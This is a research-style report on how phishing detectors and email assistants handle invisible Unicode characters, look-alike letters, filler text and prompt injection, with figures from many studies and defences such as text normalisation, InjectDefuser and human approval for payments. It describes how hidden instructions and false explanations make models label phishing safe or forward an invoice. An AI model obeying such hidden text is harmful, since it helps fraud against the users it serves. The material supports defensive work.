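Tan and colleagues also found that models missed requests that seemed to continue work already under way more often than requests that used urgency or authority. They tested this directly with emails produced from a set of instructions intended to evade many models. GPT-5.4 detected 25% of these emails, but it detected all of them when the researchers replaced the appeal to ongoing work with urgency and authority. The same change raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's detection rate from 67% to 100%. The batches are small, but the results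 support the explanation that rewriting works because it removes pressure on the reader, which detectors use as a clue.

Of nine other models, none used in the tuning, five detected at least 10 of the 11 emails written from those general instructions (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4.6). GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite detected one each, and Qwen-Turbo and Qwen-Max detected none. A company that chooses a cheaper model to screen its mail can therefore lose nearly all protection against this kind of email, even if the model does well on old phishing collections.

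As with Grok-3, the best results look less impressive once false alarms are counted. Over seven batches, GPT-5.6 reported all 82 phishing emails, but also 20 of the 58 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 80 of the phishing emails and only two of the harmless ones, so a model can achieve high recall on tuned phishing without treating everything as suspicious. However, the researchers had asked for harmless emails that were easy to tell from phishing, and a genuine request with a deadline and a link would be a harder test.

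## Invisible and altered characters

Rewriting changes the words of a phishing email. An attacker can also leave the visible words alone and use look-alike letters or invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, includes many of both. The word "card" in the library's reminder could therefore reach a detector in several forms that look the same to a reader:

| Form | Characters the program receives |
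|---|---|
| Ordinary | c, a, r, d |
| Look-alike letter | c, Cyrillic а, r, d |
| Zero-width space | c, a, zero-width space, r, d |
| Tag character | c, a, tag space, r, d |

A zero-width space marks a point where a line may break, without leaving a visible gap. Tag characters are invisible copies of the ordinary keyboard characters, originally intended for labelling the language of a text. That use is largely obsolete, but three flag emojis still depend on them. The flag of Wales, for example, is a black flag emoji followed by tag characters that spell "gbwls".

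### What happens to a broken word

A keyword filter that searches for "card" finds only the ordinary form. The altered form can also disrupt a language model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer probably has a single token for "card", which appeared many times in the model's training data. If a tag space is inserted in the middle, the tokenizer may produce "ca", something rare, and "rd". Some tokenizers replace a character outside their vocabulary with a general "unknown" token. Others split it into bytes, the small units in which computers store text. A tag character takes up four bytes, so one insertion can turn one token into as many as six.

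The effect of these characters depends on the model. BERT's standard tokenizer deletes zero-width and tag characters, while RoBERTa's keeps them, so two detectors fine-tuned on the same emails can react differently to the same trick. Neither tokenizer converts Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. A fine-tuned classifier has learned which tokens tend to appear in phishing, and its training emails probably contained few of the fragments that altered words are split into. A large prompted model was trained on far more damaged and misspelled text, so it may infer the word from context. It might also treat the odd characters as a warning sign.

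The characters must also be delivered intact. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered text messages to an Android phone and an iPhone. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact on both. A character that reverses the direction of text did not, because the sending phone's messaging app corrupted it.

### How much accuracy models lose

*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested look-alike letters on a RoBERTa model that detects AI-written text. The model caught every unaltered text. Swapping 5% of the characters, about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts through, and swapping 20% let 41% through. Swapping 30% had no further effect. At every level, the model's average score was almost equal to the share of texts it caught, which suggests it gave most texts a score near 0 or 1. If so, moderately lowering the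 threshold would catch few of the missed texts.

*Antares-Smaug* (2026) compared 16 changes to the text. The table shows the share of one fine-tuned model's correct answers that were lost under eight of these changes.

| Change | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Zero-width space after every character | 72% |
| Full-width letters, a wide form used with East Asian text | 71% |
| Cyrillic look-alike for every letter that has one | 57% |
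| Invisible variation selectors after 30% of characters | 54% |
| Added accents | 12.4% |
| Greek look-alikes, at a rate of 30% | 11.8% |
| Cyrillic look-alikes, at a rate of 10% | 5.7% |
| Character that reverses text direction | 2.6% |

The loss closely followed the growth in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96. However, several of the most damaging changes also altered the most characters, so the correlation can't separate the two causes. Accents and full-width letters would also be poor disguises, since a reader can see them.

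Prompted models did well in an older test on spam text messages. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) altered 300 spam messages using misspellings, invisible characters and look-alike characters. GPT-4, prompted without examples, caught 98.7% to 99.7% of the altered spam, and a fine-tuned LLaMA-2 with 13 billion weights caught 96.4% to 98.2%. On ordinary spam, they caught only 86% and 88%, respectively. The alterations may have made the messages look more suspicious, or the two tests may have differed in some other way. *SpaLLM-Guard* altered only spam, so its results don't show whether the models would also flag a legitimate message containing odd characters.

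Evidence on newer models is indirect. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026), spaces inside words made it harder for language models to find missing or added lines in a document. Performance recovered when a space separated every character, so partly broken text can be harder for a model than completely broken text.

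*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models recognise many look-alike characters but miss others, including a version of the digit 7 that people can read easily. Models can sometimes read invisible characters too. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) found that OpenAI's models were better at decoding messages hidden in zero-width characters, while Anthropic's were better at decoding those hidden in tag characters.

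None of these experiments used phishing emails, so how well current prompted models detect phishing disguised in this way is still unknown.

### Tag characters in a real campaign

Criminals already use the method at scale. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a campaign that Microsoft found while looking for prompt injection. Tag characters had become well known in AI security as a way to hide instructions that a model can read and a person can't see, so Microsoft wrote a rule to detect them in email. The first version kept matching legitimate messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from security products, mailbox providers and researchers.

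The rule matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday, 8 February 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign paused at weekends, but matches had also been low during the preceding week. Volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%, and it dropped sharply again after 15 May.

The emails offered business loans, lines of credit and advance funding. The sender had put an invisible tag space inside words such as "funding". About 96% of the matches came from finance-themed domains, whose names recombined a small set of words such as "capital", "boost" and "guardian". Most of the mail went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform, so it came from servers with a good reputation. Most of the messages contained links to the platform's tracking addresses. Fortra had documented the wider campaign before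 the tag characters appeared, and the campaign continued after the sender stopped using them.

Microsoft concluded that the tag characters were meant to evade filters, not to instruct AI assistants. The sampled messages support this, because the characters split up financial terms and spelled out no hidden text. The messages don't show which filters the sender was targeting. Microsoft suggests that machine-learning classifiers were the more valuable target, but the same insertion would also defeat a simple keyword list.

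It is also unclear how well the trick worked. Microsoft's product flagged over 99% of the messages through checks that did not depend on spotting the tag characters, including the reputation of senders and links. Such checks work however the words are spelled, so this figure doesn't show whether the characters misled the text classifiers. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters do not change its moderation system's verdicts. If so, the characters did not help the sender get past that system, which still let much of the mail through.

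### Cleaning the text first

Microsoft's main recommendation is to normalise text, which means converting it to a standard form, before checking it for keywords or other signs of phishing. It gives the same advice for email that an AI assistant will read. It also recommends treating tag characters outside flag emojis as a strong warning sign, because they are so rare in ordinary mail. A system that deletes them without recording them would lose that evidence. A full cleaning process could have five steps:

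1. Record any invisible characters and any words that mix alphabets.
2. Delete the invisible characters from a copy of the email.
3. Convert variant forms, such as full-width letters, to ordinary ones.
4. Replace look-alike letters, using a table of characters that people confuse.
5. Classify the cleaned copy along with the record from the first step, and deliver the original if it passes.

Standard Unicode normalisation covers only the third step. *Data interference* (2025), a study of how emojis and look-alike characters distort language research, describes which characters normalisation treats as equivalent. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and normalisation makes the two the same. Unicode treats the Latin and Cyrillic "a" as different letters, so normalisation alone would leave the Cyrillic letter in place. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*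 (2026) proposes Unicode normalisation as a defence against look-alikes in phishing text messages but leaves testing to future work.

Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of the message and extract the text with optical character recognition. The detector then gets roughly the text the recipient sees, so invisible characters have no effect.

Salman and colleagues took another approach, combining models with different designs and tokenizers and flagging a message if any one of them did. The combination caught much more altered spam but also raised more false alarms. The spam it caught included spam with look-alike letters, against which training on other kinds of altered text had given limited protection.

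### Spelling correction under attack

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* tested more aggressive cleaning. The researchers trained five conventional classifiers, none of them a language model, on old phishing emails and Enron mail. Basic preprocessing lowercased the text, removed numbers and special characters, and translated foreign-language emails into English. Advanced preprocessing also corrected spelling and split words that had been run together. Together, these steps would turn "acc0unt" into "accunt" and then into "account".

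Four attacks altered characters in 498 phishing emails. DeepWordBug inserted, deleted, swapped and replaced characters, while Pruthi imitated typing errors. The third attack was a version of TextBugger limited to character changes, and the fourth was the researchers' own, which included look-alike characters. The table covers only emails that had misled the classifier and gives the share it labelled correctly after the altered text was preprocessed.

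| Attack | Neural network, basic | Neural network, advanced | SVM, basic | SVM, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 18% | 89% | 85% | 78% |
| Pruthi | 7% | 53% | 80% | 71% |
| TextBugger | 42% | 63% | 36% | 68% |
| Researchers' own | 22% | 89% | 19% | 87% |

Spelling correction helped the neural network against all four attacks but made the SVM worse against two of them. The table exaggerates the benefit because it leaves out the emails that the attack failed to disguise. In the last row, the attack misled the basic network on 276 emails and the advanced one on 382. If each network still caught the emails on which the attack had failed, overall recall after preprocessing rose from 49% to 79%. This 30-point gain is large, but it is less than half of the 67-point gain in the table.

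The extra cleaning sometimes worsened results on unaltered mail. The basic network had the best F1 in the test on later emails, at 86.6%, and spelling correction lowered it to 84.4%. Based on the published precision and recall, the advanced network caught about 136 more phishing emails than the basic one but wrongly flagged about 435 more legitimate ones. Across all 15 combinations of classifier and text representation, the advanced version had a higher F1 in nine and a lower F1 in six, although the study describes it as consistently better.

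The study also tested 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. The neural network's recall rose from about 98% to 100%, a difference of two emails, but the SVM's fell from 100% to 92%. Text from a language model usually has few spelling mistakes to correct, so a large benefit would be surprising.

These results are weak evidence about invisible characters, which were not among the listed attacks. The random forest's results for DeepWordBug and Pruthi are identical, down to the average number of queries, so one set is probably a copying error. The attacks also selected their changes without accounting for spelling correction. An attacker who knew about the correction could look for misspellings that the software corrects to the wrong word.

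### Damage to legitimate mail

Cleaning rules that suit English can damage text in other languages. Persian uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to keep parts of some words from joining. Several South Asian scripts use invisible characters to control the shapes of letters. Deleting these characters can change the spelling or appearance of an ordinary word. Deleting the invisible tag characters in the Welsh flag emoji turns it into a plain black flag.

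Replacing look-alike letters is riskier still. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, consists entirely of letters that look Latin, so a program that replaces every look-alike would turn it into the English word "cop". Removing accents makes the French words "péché" (sin) and "pêche" (peach) identical. English spelling correction can alter foreign names, or fix a misspelled brand name that would have been evidence of phishing.

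The preprocessing study can't show how often such errors cause false alarms, because it translated foreign-language emails into English. An operator can reduce these errors by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, and by keeping the invisible characters that a script needs. The first rule would protect "сор" in a Russian email, but would miss an English word that an attacker spelled entirely in Cyrillic letters. To catch that, the program would have to check the word against the language of the surrounding text.

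## Instructions to the model hidden in phishing emails

Microsoft found the loan campaign while looking for emails that use tag characters to hide instructions to an AI model, but the campaign used them only to split words. An attacker can also hide instructions in white text, in a comment in the email's code, or below a long blank space. For example, a fake renewal notice from the town library might contain a hidden instruction to label the email legitimate. This technique, called prompt injection, is a greater threat to detectors that follow written instructions than to those that only compute a score.

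### Commands and filler

Chat models learn to follow instructions from training examples where the correct response does what the text requests. An instruction in an email can trigger the same behaviour in a prompted detector. To succeed, the attacker only has to make "legitimate" a more likely next word than "phishing".

A classification head is not trained to follow instructions, so a hidden instruction affects its score only as other text does. If the training set included phishing emails with similar instructions, the instruction would probably raise the score. Reversing the instruction so that it calls for the label "phishing" would show the difference between the two designs. A model that follows the instruction would flag more emails, while the head's score would probably change much as it did with the original instruction.

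An attacker can still mislead a head with filler. Suppose a simplified detector scores each word, averages the scores and converts the average to a probability with the function σ. A 50-word phishing email with an average score of 3 gets a 95% probability of phishing. If the attacker adds 150 hidden words from a harmless newsletter, which average −2, the overall average falls to −0.75 and the probability to 32%. Real models combine words in more complicated ways, but criminals do use the method. *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026) describes more than one million phishing emails in which the security company Barracuda found extra text intended to mislead AI filters.

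### Models trained to write a label

A detector fine-tuned to write "phishing" or "legitimate" generates text, as a prompted model does, but it has been trained to do so for only one task. Whether it would follow instructions hidden in an email probably depends on whether the model could follow instructions before fine-tuning.

The closest evidence comes from *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (Suri and McCrae, 2025), in which four models were trained to summarise product reviews using 1,500 sets of reviews with summaries. Three were base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The fourth, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had already been trained to follow them. Suri and McCrae then added instructions to the reviews, either to end the summary with a particular word or to give the current date, and tried 72 versions of each.

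| Fine-tuned model | Added the word | Gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 0.5 billion weights | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen1.5, 4 billion weights | 26% | 24% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 17% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning on one task did not stop GPT-3.5-Turbo from following other instructions. The base models did not follow most of them, although they had evidently learned something from web text, which contains plenty of instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo also differs from the base models in size and design, so comparing the base and instruction-following versions of the same model would isolate the cause of this difference.

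Suri and McCrae also conclude that models that write better summaries are easier to hijack. They base this on four models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had an advantage on the quality measure because GPT-3.5 wrote the reference summaries.

A phishing detector can reject any output other than its two labels, which would block both of these attacks. It would not block an order to write "legitimate", because that is a permitted answer. The experiment therefore does not show how vulnerable detectors that write their labels are to such orders. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune the same model twice, once with a classification head and once to write its label, then add the same orders to the same phishing emails.

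### One order in 1,000 phishing emails

Hasan and colleagues tested prompted detectors on 1,000 phishing emails, each with an added instruction to classify all emails as safe. Grok-3 labelled 12.3% of the emails safe, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. The paper treats these percentages as attack success rates, but it gives no results for the same emails without the instruction. The models may have labelled some of them safe anyway.

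The paper's other tests allow a rough estimate of how many. The 1,000 emails came from a set that also contained 1,000 legitimate ones. Without the order, accuracy on the full set was 95% for GPT-4o, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 88% for Grok-3, or 100, 120 and 240 errors, counting both missed phishing and false alarms. In the smaller test with 180 legitimate emails, the same instruction produced false positive rates of about 7%, 5% and 21%. Applying those rates to the 1,000 legitimate emails gives the estimates below.

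| Model | All errors, no order | Estimated false alarms | Estimated phishing missed, no order | Phishing missed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 120 | 50 | 70 | 13 |
| Grok-3 | 240 | 210 | 30 | 123 |

By these estimates, the order misled Grok-3 on about 90 emails and had little effect on GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4 caught more phishing with the order than without it. The estimates assume that Hasan and colleagues used the same instruction in the injection test, and each false positive rate comes from a small sample. With false positive rates from their separate test on English mail, the estimated effect has the same direction for Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4. For GPT-4o, those rates imply that it would have missed almost no phishing without the order, so the order could account for all 42 missed emails.

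### Six orders in rephrased emails

The second test has a better control. Hasan and colleagues separately added six texts, some of them orders and others false assurances, to each of the 189 phishing emails that GPT-4o had rephrased, which made 1,134 emails. The models had already classified the 189 emails without any added text. If the additions had no effect, each model should have missed six times as many emails as before.

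| Model | Missed without added text | Expected with six texts if they had no effect | Missed with six texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 189 | 48 of 1,134 | 13 of 1,134 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 of 189 | 144 of 1,134 | 33 of 1,134 |
| Grok-3 | 0 of 189 | 0 of 1,134 | 18 of 1,134 |

The added text cut Claude Sonnet 4's misses by 77% compared with the expected number, and GPT-4o's by 73%, although Hasan and colleagues call Claude Sonnet 4 the most susceptible model because it missed the most emails. Only Grok-3 did worse than expected, as in the first test. The most likely explanation for the improvement is that an assurance of safety makes an email look suspicious, so the attack exposed some of the phishing that rephrasing had disguised.

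The results also depend heavily on the choice of emails. At its 12.3% rate from the first test, the order would have fooled Grok-3 on 23 of the 189 rephrased emails, but all six texts together fooled it only 18 times. All three models had caught the original versions of these 189 emails, while the 1,000 included some that were harder to recognise.

The paper gives only totals, so it is unclear which of the six texts worked. One might have helped the attacker while the other five backfired. All six were plain visible text, which a victim could have read.

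### False explanations on phishing pages

Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, found much higher success rates when they attacked detectors of phishing websites. They built imitation login pages for ten brands and put each of 25 messages in each of eight places, making 2,000 pages. The models received each page's code, a screenshot and the address. Without the messages, every model labelled all ten pages as phishing in five trials, so the failures can be attributed to the added text.

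The researchers used a minimal prompt and a detailed one that explained how to examine the domain, appearance and code. They also injected messages into 25 real phishing pages that every model had detected. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Built pages, minimal prompt | Built pages, detailed prompt | Real pages, minimal prompt | Real pages, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
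| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 70.2% | 43.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 77.8% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 67.1% | 45.3% |

These figures count any answer other than "phishing" as a success for the attacker, including refusals and answers in the wrong format. Some messages were written to cause such answers, for example by requesting a different output format or a very long text. An operator can send these cases to a person instead of letting them through, so the share of phishing that reaches victims could be lower.

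The most effective messages were false explanations, such as a claim that the page belonged to a university's security training. With the minimal prompt, these succeeded 58.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. A false explanation can work without an order because the model may treat it as evidence. It also accounts for the page's suspicious features, which an order to answer "safe" does not. This may be one reason the attacks worked better than those in the email experiment, although the inputs and models also differed.

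The text generally worked better in hidden places, such as code comments and page descriptions, than on the visible page. Putting it in the web address, without changing the page itself, fooled GPT-5 in 20% of 200 tests with the minimal prompt. The detailed prompt reduced that to 1%.

### Hidden text aimed at real detectors

Koide and colleagues searched real phishing pages for injections aimed at language models and found no clear examples. Security companies have found such injections in email, but most contain filler text rather than instructions to the model.

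Bertiger and Wescott, who work at the email security company Sublime, describe a fake cloud-storage notice that hid the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size text. Another phishing email, about health insurance, contained a passage from a romance novel in nearly the same colour as the background. They call this prompt injection, although neither text gives the model an instruction. Attacks with explicit commands made up less than 1% of what they saw. Sublime's product caught both examples, and Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but added that it could. A security company mainly learns about attacks that its product catches or its customers report, so this is weak evidence that none has succeeded.

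Some attackers have put instructions to the detector in their emails. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden instructions for a language model to classify it as benign. The hidden text also included irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse automated language detection. Sublime Security found an extortion email with commands meant to make a detector ignore the threat when reaching its verdict.

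The attacker's purpose isn't always clear. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, analyse a fake document-sharing email with small grey text below a long blank space. The text imitates information from a web browser and describes an AI assistant's task in the first person. They interpret it as an attempt to make a security scanner overlook the phishing. But the text contains no instruction to pass the email and breaks off mid-sentence, so it could also be a fragment of a real assistant's prompt that the attacker used as filler. Sublime's detector flagged the email and listed the hidden text among its reasons.

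A phishing email described in TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* seemed to target the AI tools security teams use to sort alerts. A researcher quoted in the article thought prompt injection was likely but could not rule out random padding or a false trail.

### Assistants as the target in autumn 2026

The two best-known incidents of autumn 2026 targeted assistants that help people manage their email, not detectors. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had already described malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. According to Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026), the company reported a campaign in October 2026 that used a separate trick for each reader.

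The human reader saw what looked like internal correspondence, with a password-protected attachment and the password in the message. Security software has difficulty inspecting such attachments. Hidden text could make an AI assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. A recipient who had ignored the email might then return to it after reading the summary. In another example, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for a summariser to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details.

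These attacks begin after the email has passed the filter. The sender in the Barracuda sample used a public-sector domain, and the email had a trusted spam score. Barracuda did not report how common the campaign was, and Mascellino mentions no victim whose assistant followed the hidden text.

The second incident involved an assistant that could act on mail. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoice fraud emails with hidden instructions that Sublime saw on 22 October 2026. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and contained invoices for about $88,000 from an impersonated cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company, added a fake reply chain and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire.

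An invisible part of the email contained an instruction, written in tag characters, to forward the message and its PDF to an address at the recipient's company that looked like one for accounts payable. If an assistant followed it, the payments staff could receive the invoice from a colleague's mailbox instead of from a stranger.

Sublime tried the attack on several models. Some left the hidden text out of their output, some included it in a summary, and others flagged it as an injection and recommended reporting the email. Repeating an instruction in a summary is less serious than forwarding the invoice, so these tests don't establish how often the fraud would work. Trent reports no case in which an assistant forwarded an invoice.

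In a laboratory test, Forcepoint, another security company, showed that hidden text can control a summariser with no safeguards. The summary of the injected email gave different dates, omitted much of the information and listed an invoice amount more than five times the real one. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that the same text may not reach a commercial assistant, depending on how the product extracts the email. A product that passes on only displayed text would keep many hidden instructions from reaching the model.

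### Separating the email from the instructions

Koide and colleagues tested a defence called InjectDefuser, which works in four steps:

1. The prompt encloses the page between markers with a random identifier. The attacker can't predict the identifier, so a fake end marker won't match.
2. The prompt tells the model to treat everything between the markers as evidence, including orders and claims that the page is for research or training.
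3. A search identifies the brand on the page and adds its known web domains to the prompt.
4. A program checks that the answer has the required format, repairs small errors and treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation.

The table gives the attack success rate with this defence, along with the share of 250 legitimate websites that each model flagged.

| Model | Attacks on built pages | Attacks on real pages | Legitimate sites flagged, minimal prompt | Legitimate sites flagged, with defence |
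|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3% | 8.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 26.1% | 25.8% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.7% | 48.0% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

The defence worked well for GPT-5 without adding false alarms. It also made Gemma 3 harder to fool, but the model then flagged a quarter of legitimate sites, so some of the improvement probably came from flagging more pages overall. Even with the defence, Llama 4 Maverick failed on about half of the real pages.

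With the defence in place, GPT-5 failed in 20 of 225 tests on real pages, compared with five of 2,000 on the built ones. The researchers tested the defence as a whole, so these results can't show which steps helped most. GPT-5 took 14.65 seconds per site, including about three for InjectDefuser, which may be acceptable for investigating suspicious links but slow for checking every email.

Markers in a prompt are still text, and the model has to learn to respect them. *Instructional Segment Embedding* puts the distinction into the model's input instead. Each token already enters the model as a list of numbers, and the method adds a second list that depends on the token's role:

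input = E(token) + S(role)

One defense marks each token the model reads as part of an instruction or part of the data. The operator's software assigns these roles, so an attacker can choose the words in an email but not their role. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) tested this on an attack that fakes an answer to the original request and then gives a new order. Without the method, robustness was below 10% for some models, and the method improved it by about 30% to 50%. The experiment did not involve phishing, and the method requires training the model, which an operator who only rents access usually can't do.

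Sublime combines separation with limits on what its detector can do. Filar and Luthra write that its software divides an email into fields and marks as untrusted those the sender controls, such as the subject, body and links. The model can look up information but can't change anything. If its confidence in a verdict is too low, it returns "unknown" and a person reviews the email. Sublime tests changes to the system against a collection of real emails containing injected instructions, but has not published success rates that would allow a comparison with InjectDefuser.

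### Treating an injection as evidence of fraud

As with invisible characters, a system that removes a hidden instruction should record it as evidence, because few honest senders have a reason to tell a detector that their email is safe. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on rephrased emails suggest that even a prompted general-purpose model can use this clue without a separate check.

A separate classifier can also look for injections. *Fine-tuned Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Rahman, 2024) reports that a fine-tuned encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, reached 99.13% accuracy on a public dataset, with 98.33% recall and 100% precision. Those percentages fit a test of about 116 texts, 60 of them injections, with a single error. If so, the other 56 texts are too few to show how often the classifier would flag harmless emails in a real mailbox. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless emails,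 or 2,000 in every 100,000, would still produce no false alarms on a test of that size about a third of the time.

Hidden text alone is a poor reason to block an email. Marketing emails often contain an invisible line that appears only as a preview in the inbox, and a security newsletter may quote an injection to explain it. When Bobe and colleagues used a model to search old emails for injections, it flagged jokes and chain letters. A rule that requires both hidden text and an instruction to an AI system would avoid many of these mistakes, but it would miss filler and false explanations.

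Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* acknowledges that no current method prevents injection completely. Restricting the permissions of assistants that act on mail limits the damage from an attack that gets through. The October invoice fraud required an assistant that could forward mail without approval. If the assistant had needed the controller's approval, the controller could have refused the request produced by the hidden order. Mascellino reports that Barracuda likewise recommends human approval for payments and changes to supplier details.

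## Detectors that read whole web pages

Many phishing emails lead to a fake login page. A detector that opens the page can read its address and code, take a screenshot, and check whether the brand shown on the page owns the page's domain.

Suppose a fraudster copies the town library's renewal page. They can reproduce the logo, colours and text, but they can't serve the copy from northfield-library.example without breaking into the library's systems. A detector can use this in three steps:

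1. It identifies the brand on the page.
2. It finds the domains that belong to that brand, either in a list or from what a language model learned in training.
3. It flags the page if its domain is not one of them.

Rewording the page does not change its domain, so the attacker has to hide the brand from the detector or get the detector to accept the wrong domain. The check also fails if the page doesn't impersonate anyone, which *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* (2026) describes as the clearest limitation of its own screenshot detector.

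### Language models and logo matchers on the same sites

Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested seven language models on 19,131 phishing sites and 243 legitimate ones, each for a different brand. The phishing sites came from 445,011 addresses reported to APWG between January and September 2024, two-thirds of which their crawler could reach. Ji and Kim focused on the 200 most common brands, grouped similar screenshots, and kept at most three from each group.

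Six of the seven models took part in the detection test. The other, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, reads only text. Each model received each page's address, screenshot and shortened code, and could answer that it was uncertain. Ji and Kim compared the models with two older deep-learning detectors. Phishpedia matches the page's logo to a list of brands and their domains, and PhishIntention also looks for a login form. The table gives the older detectors' results after Ji and Kim added 190 brands to the lists.

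| Detector | Phishing caught | Phishing, uncertain | Legitimate sites flagged | Legitimate sites, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 5.2% | 7 of 243 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.7% | 15 | 11 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 70.1% | 0.2% | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.2% | 29.6% | 3 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 47.2% | 0.3% | 96 | 105 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 13.9% | 73.1% | 2 | 123 |
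| Phishpedia | 43.2% | 0.2% | 3 | 0 |
| PhishIntention | 31.8% | 0.2% | 1 | 0 |

The two commercial models, both since superseded, caught more than twice as much phishing as Phishpedia. Ji and Kim conclude that language models are better at catching phishing and the older detectors are better at recognising legitimate sites. Janus is an exception among the language models, since it was uncertain about most of the phishing.

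The older detectors missed so many phishing pages partly because they rely on logos and, in PhishIntention's case, login forms. Only 46.5% of the pages had both, so PhishIntention could hardly have caught more than that. About 89% had a logo, but in nearly all of Phishpedia's misses, the logo matched known logos too weakly to count.

An operator also has to decide whether to block pages when the model is uncertain. If the operator lets them through, GPT-4.1 catches 93.9% of phishing and blocks 2.9% of legitimate sites. If the operator blocks them, GPT-4.1 catches 99.1% of phishing but blocks 25% of legitimate sites. With Gemini, blocking them raises the phishing caught to 97.2% and the legitimate sites blocked to 10.7%, which may be the better trade-off.

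### False alarms on 243 sites

A test with 243 legitimate sites can reveal a very poor detector, such as DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, which flagged 40% of them, but it can't measure the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice. GPT-4.1 raised seven false alarms, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 5.9% for its true false-alarm rate. If 1% of pages were phishing, its precision across that range would be between about 14% and 44%.

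The uncertainty is greater for PhishIntention, whose single false alarm is consistent with a false-alarm rate between 0.01% and 2.3%. Its precision under the same conditions could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 97%. GPT-4.1 and Phishpedia differ by four sites, which could easily be due to chance.

The choice of sites matters as much as their number. All 243 belong to brands that phishers imitate, so most are well known, and the older detectors had these brands on their expanded lists. Facebook's domain probably appears many thousands of times in a language model's training data, while a town library's probably doesn't appear at all. Koide and colleagues tested the harder case of little-known sites, drawing their 250 legitimate sites from the least popular tenth of a list of a million. Their sample is only slightly larger, though, so it is also too small to measure low false-alarm rates.

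### Naming the brand

Ji and Kim also varied the inputs, the prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. They did this only for the first step of the check, naming the brand, so the settings that work best there may not be the best for detecting phishing. The table shows the share of phishing pages for which each of four models named the right brand at the lowest temperature tested.

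| Input | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 94.0% | 94.5% | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Logo cut from the screenshot | 82.7% | 83.8% | 80.1% | 79.3% |
| Code | 68.1% | 71.9% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Address | 28.8% | 30.2% | 14.0% | 25.9% |
| Screenshot and address | 93.8% | 94.6% | 87.1% | 63.5% |
| Screenshot, address and code | 91.8% | 93.7% | 85.0% | 74.2% |

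The screenshot alone was nearly always the best input, and adding the address and code usually made the results worse. For example, when given only the code, GPT-4.1 identified a fake DHL page as a webinar service because the page's title mentioned webinars. Llama's results fell sharply with the address because it refused to answer for about half of the pages it got wrong.

Higher temperatures mostly lowered accuracy. Gemini's accuracy with screenshots barely changed, but DeepSeek-VL2-tiny's fell from 87.8% to 77.2%. Adding one worked example to the prompt, such as a Chase logo with the correct answer, lowered Gemini's accuracy with screenshots by nearly two percentage points and GPT-4.1's by less than one.

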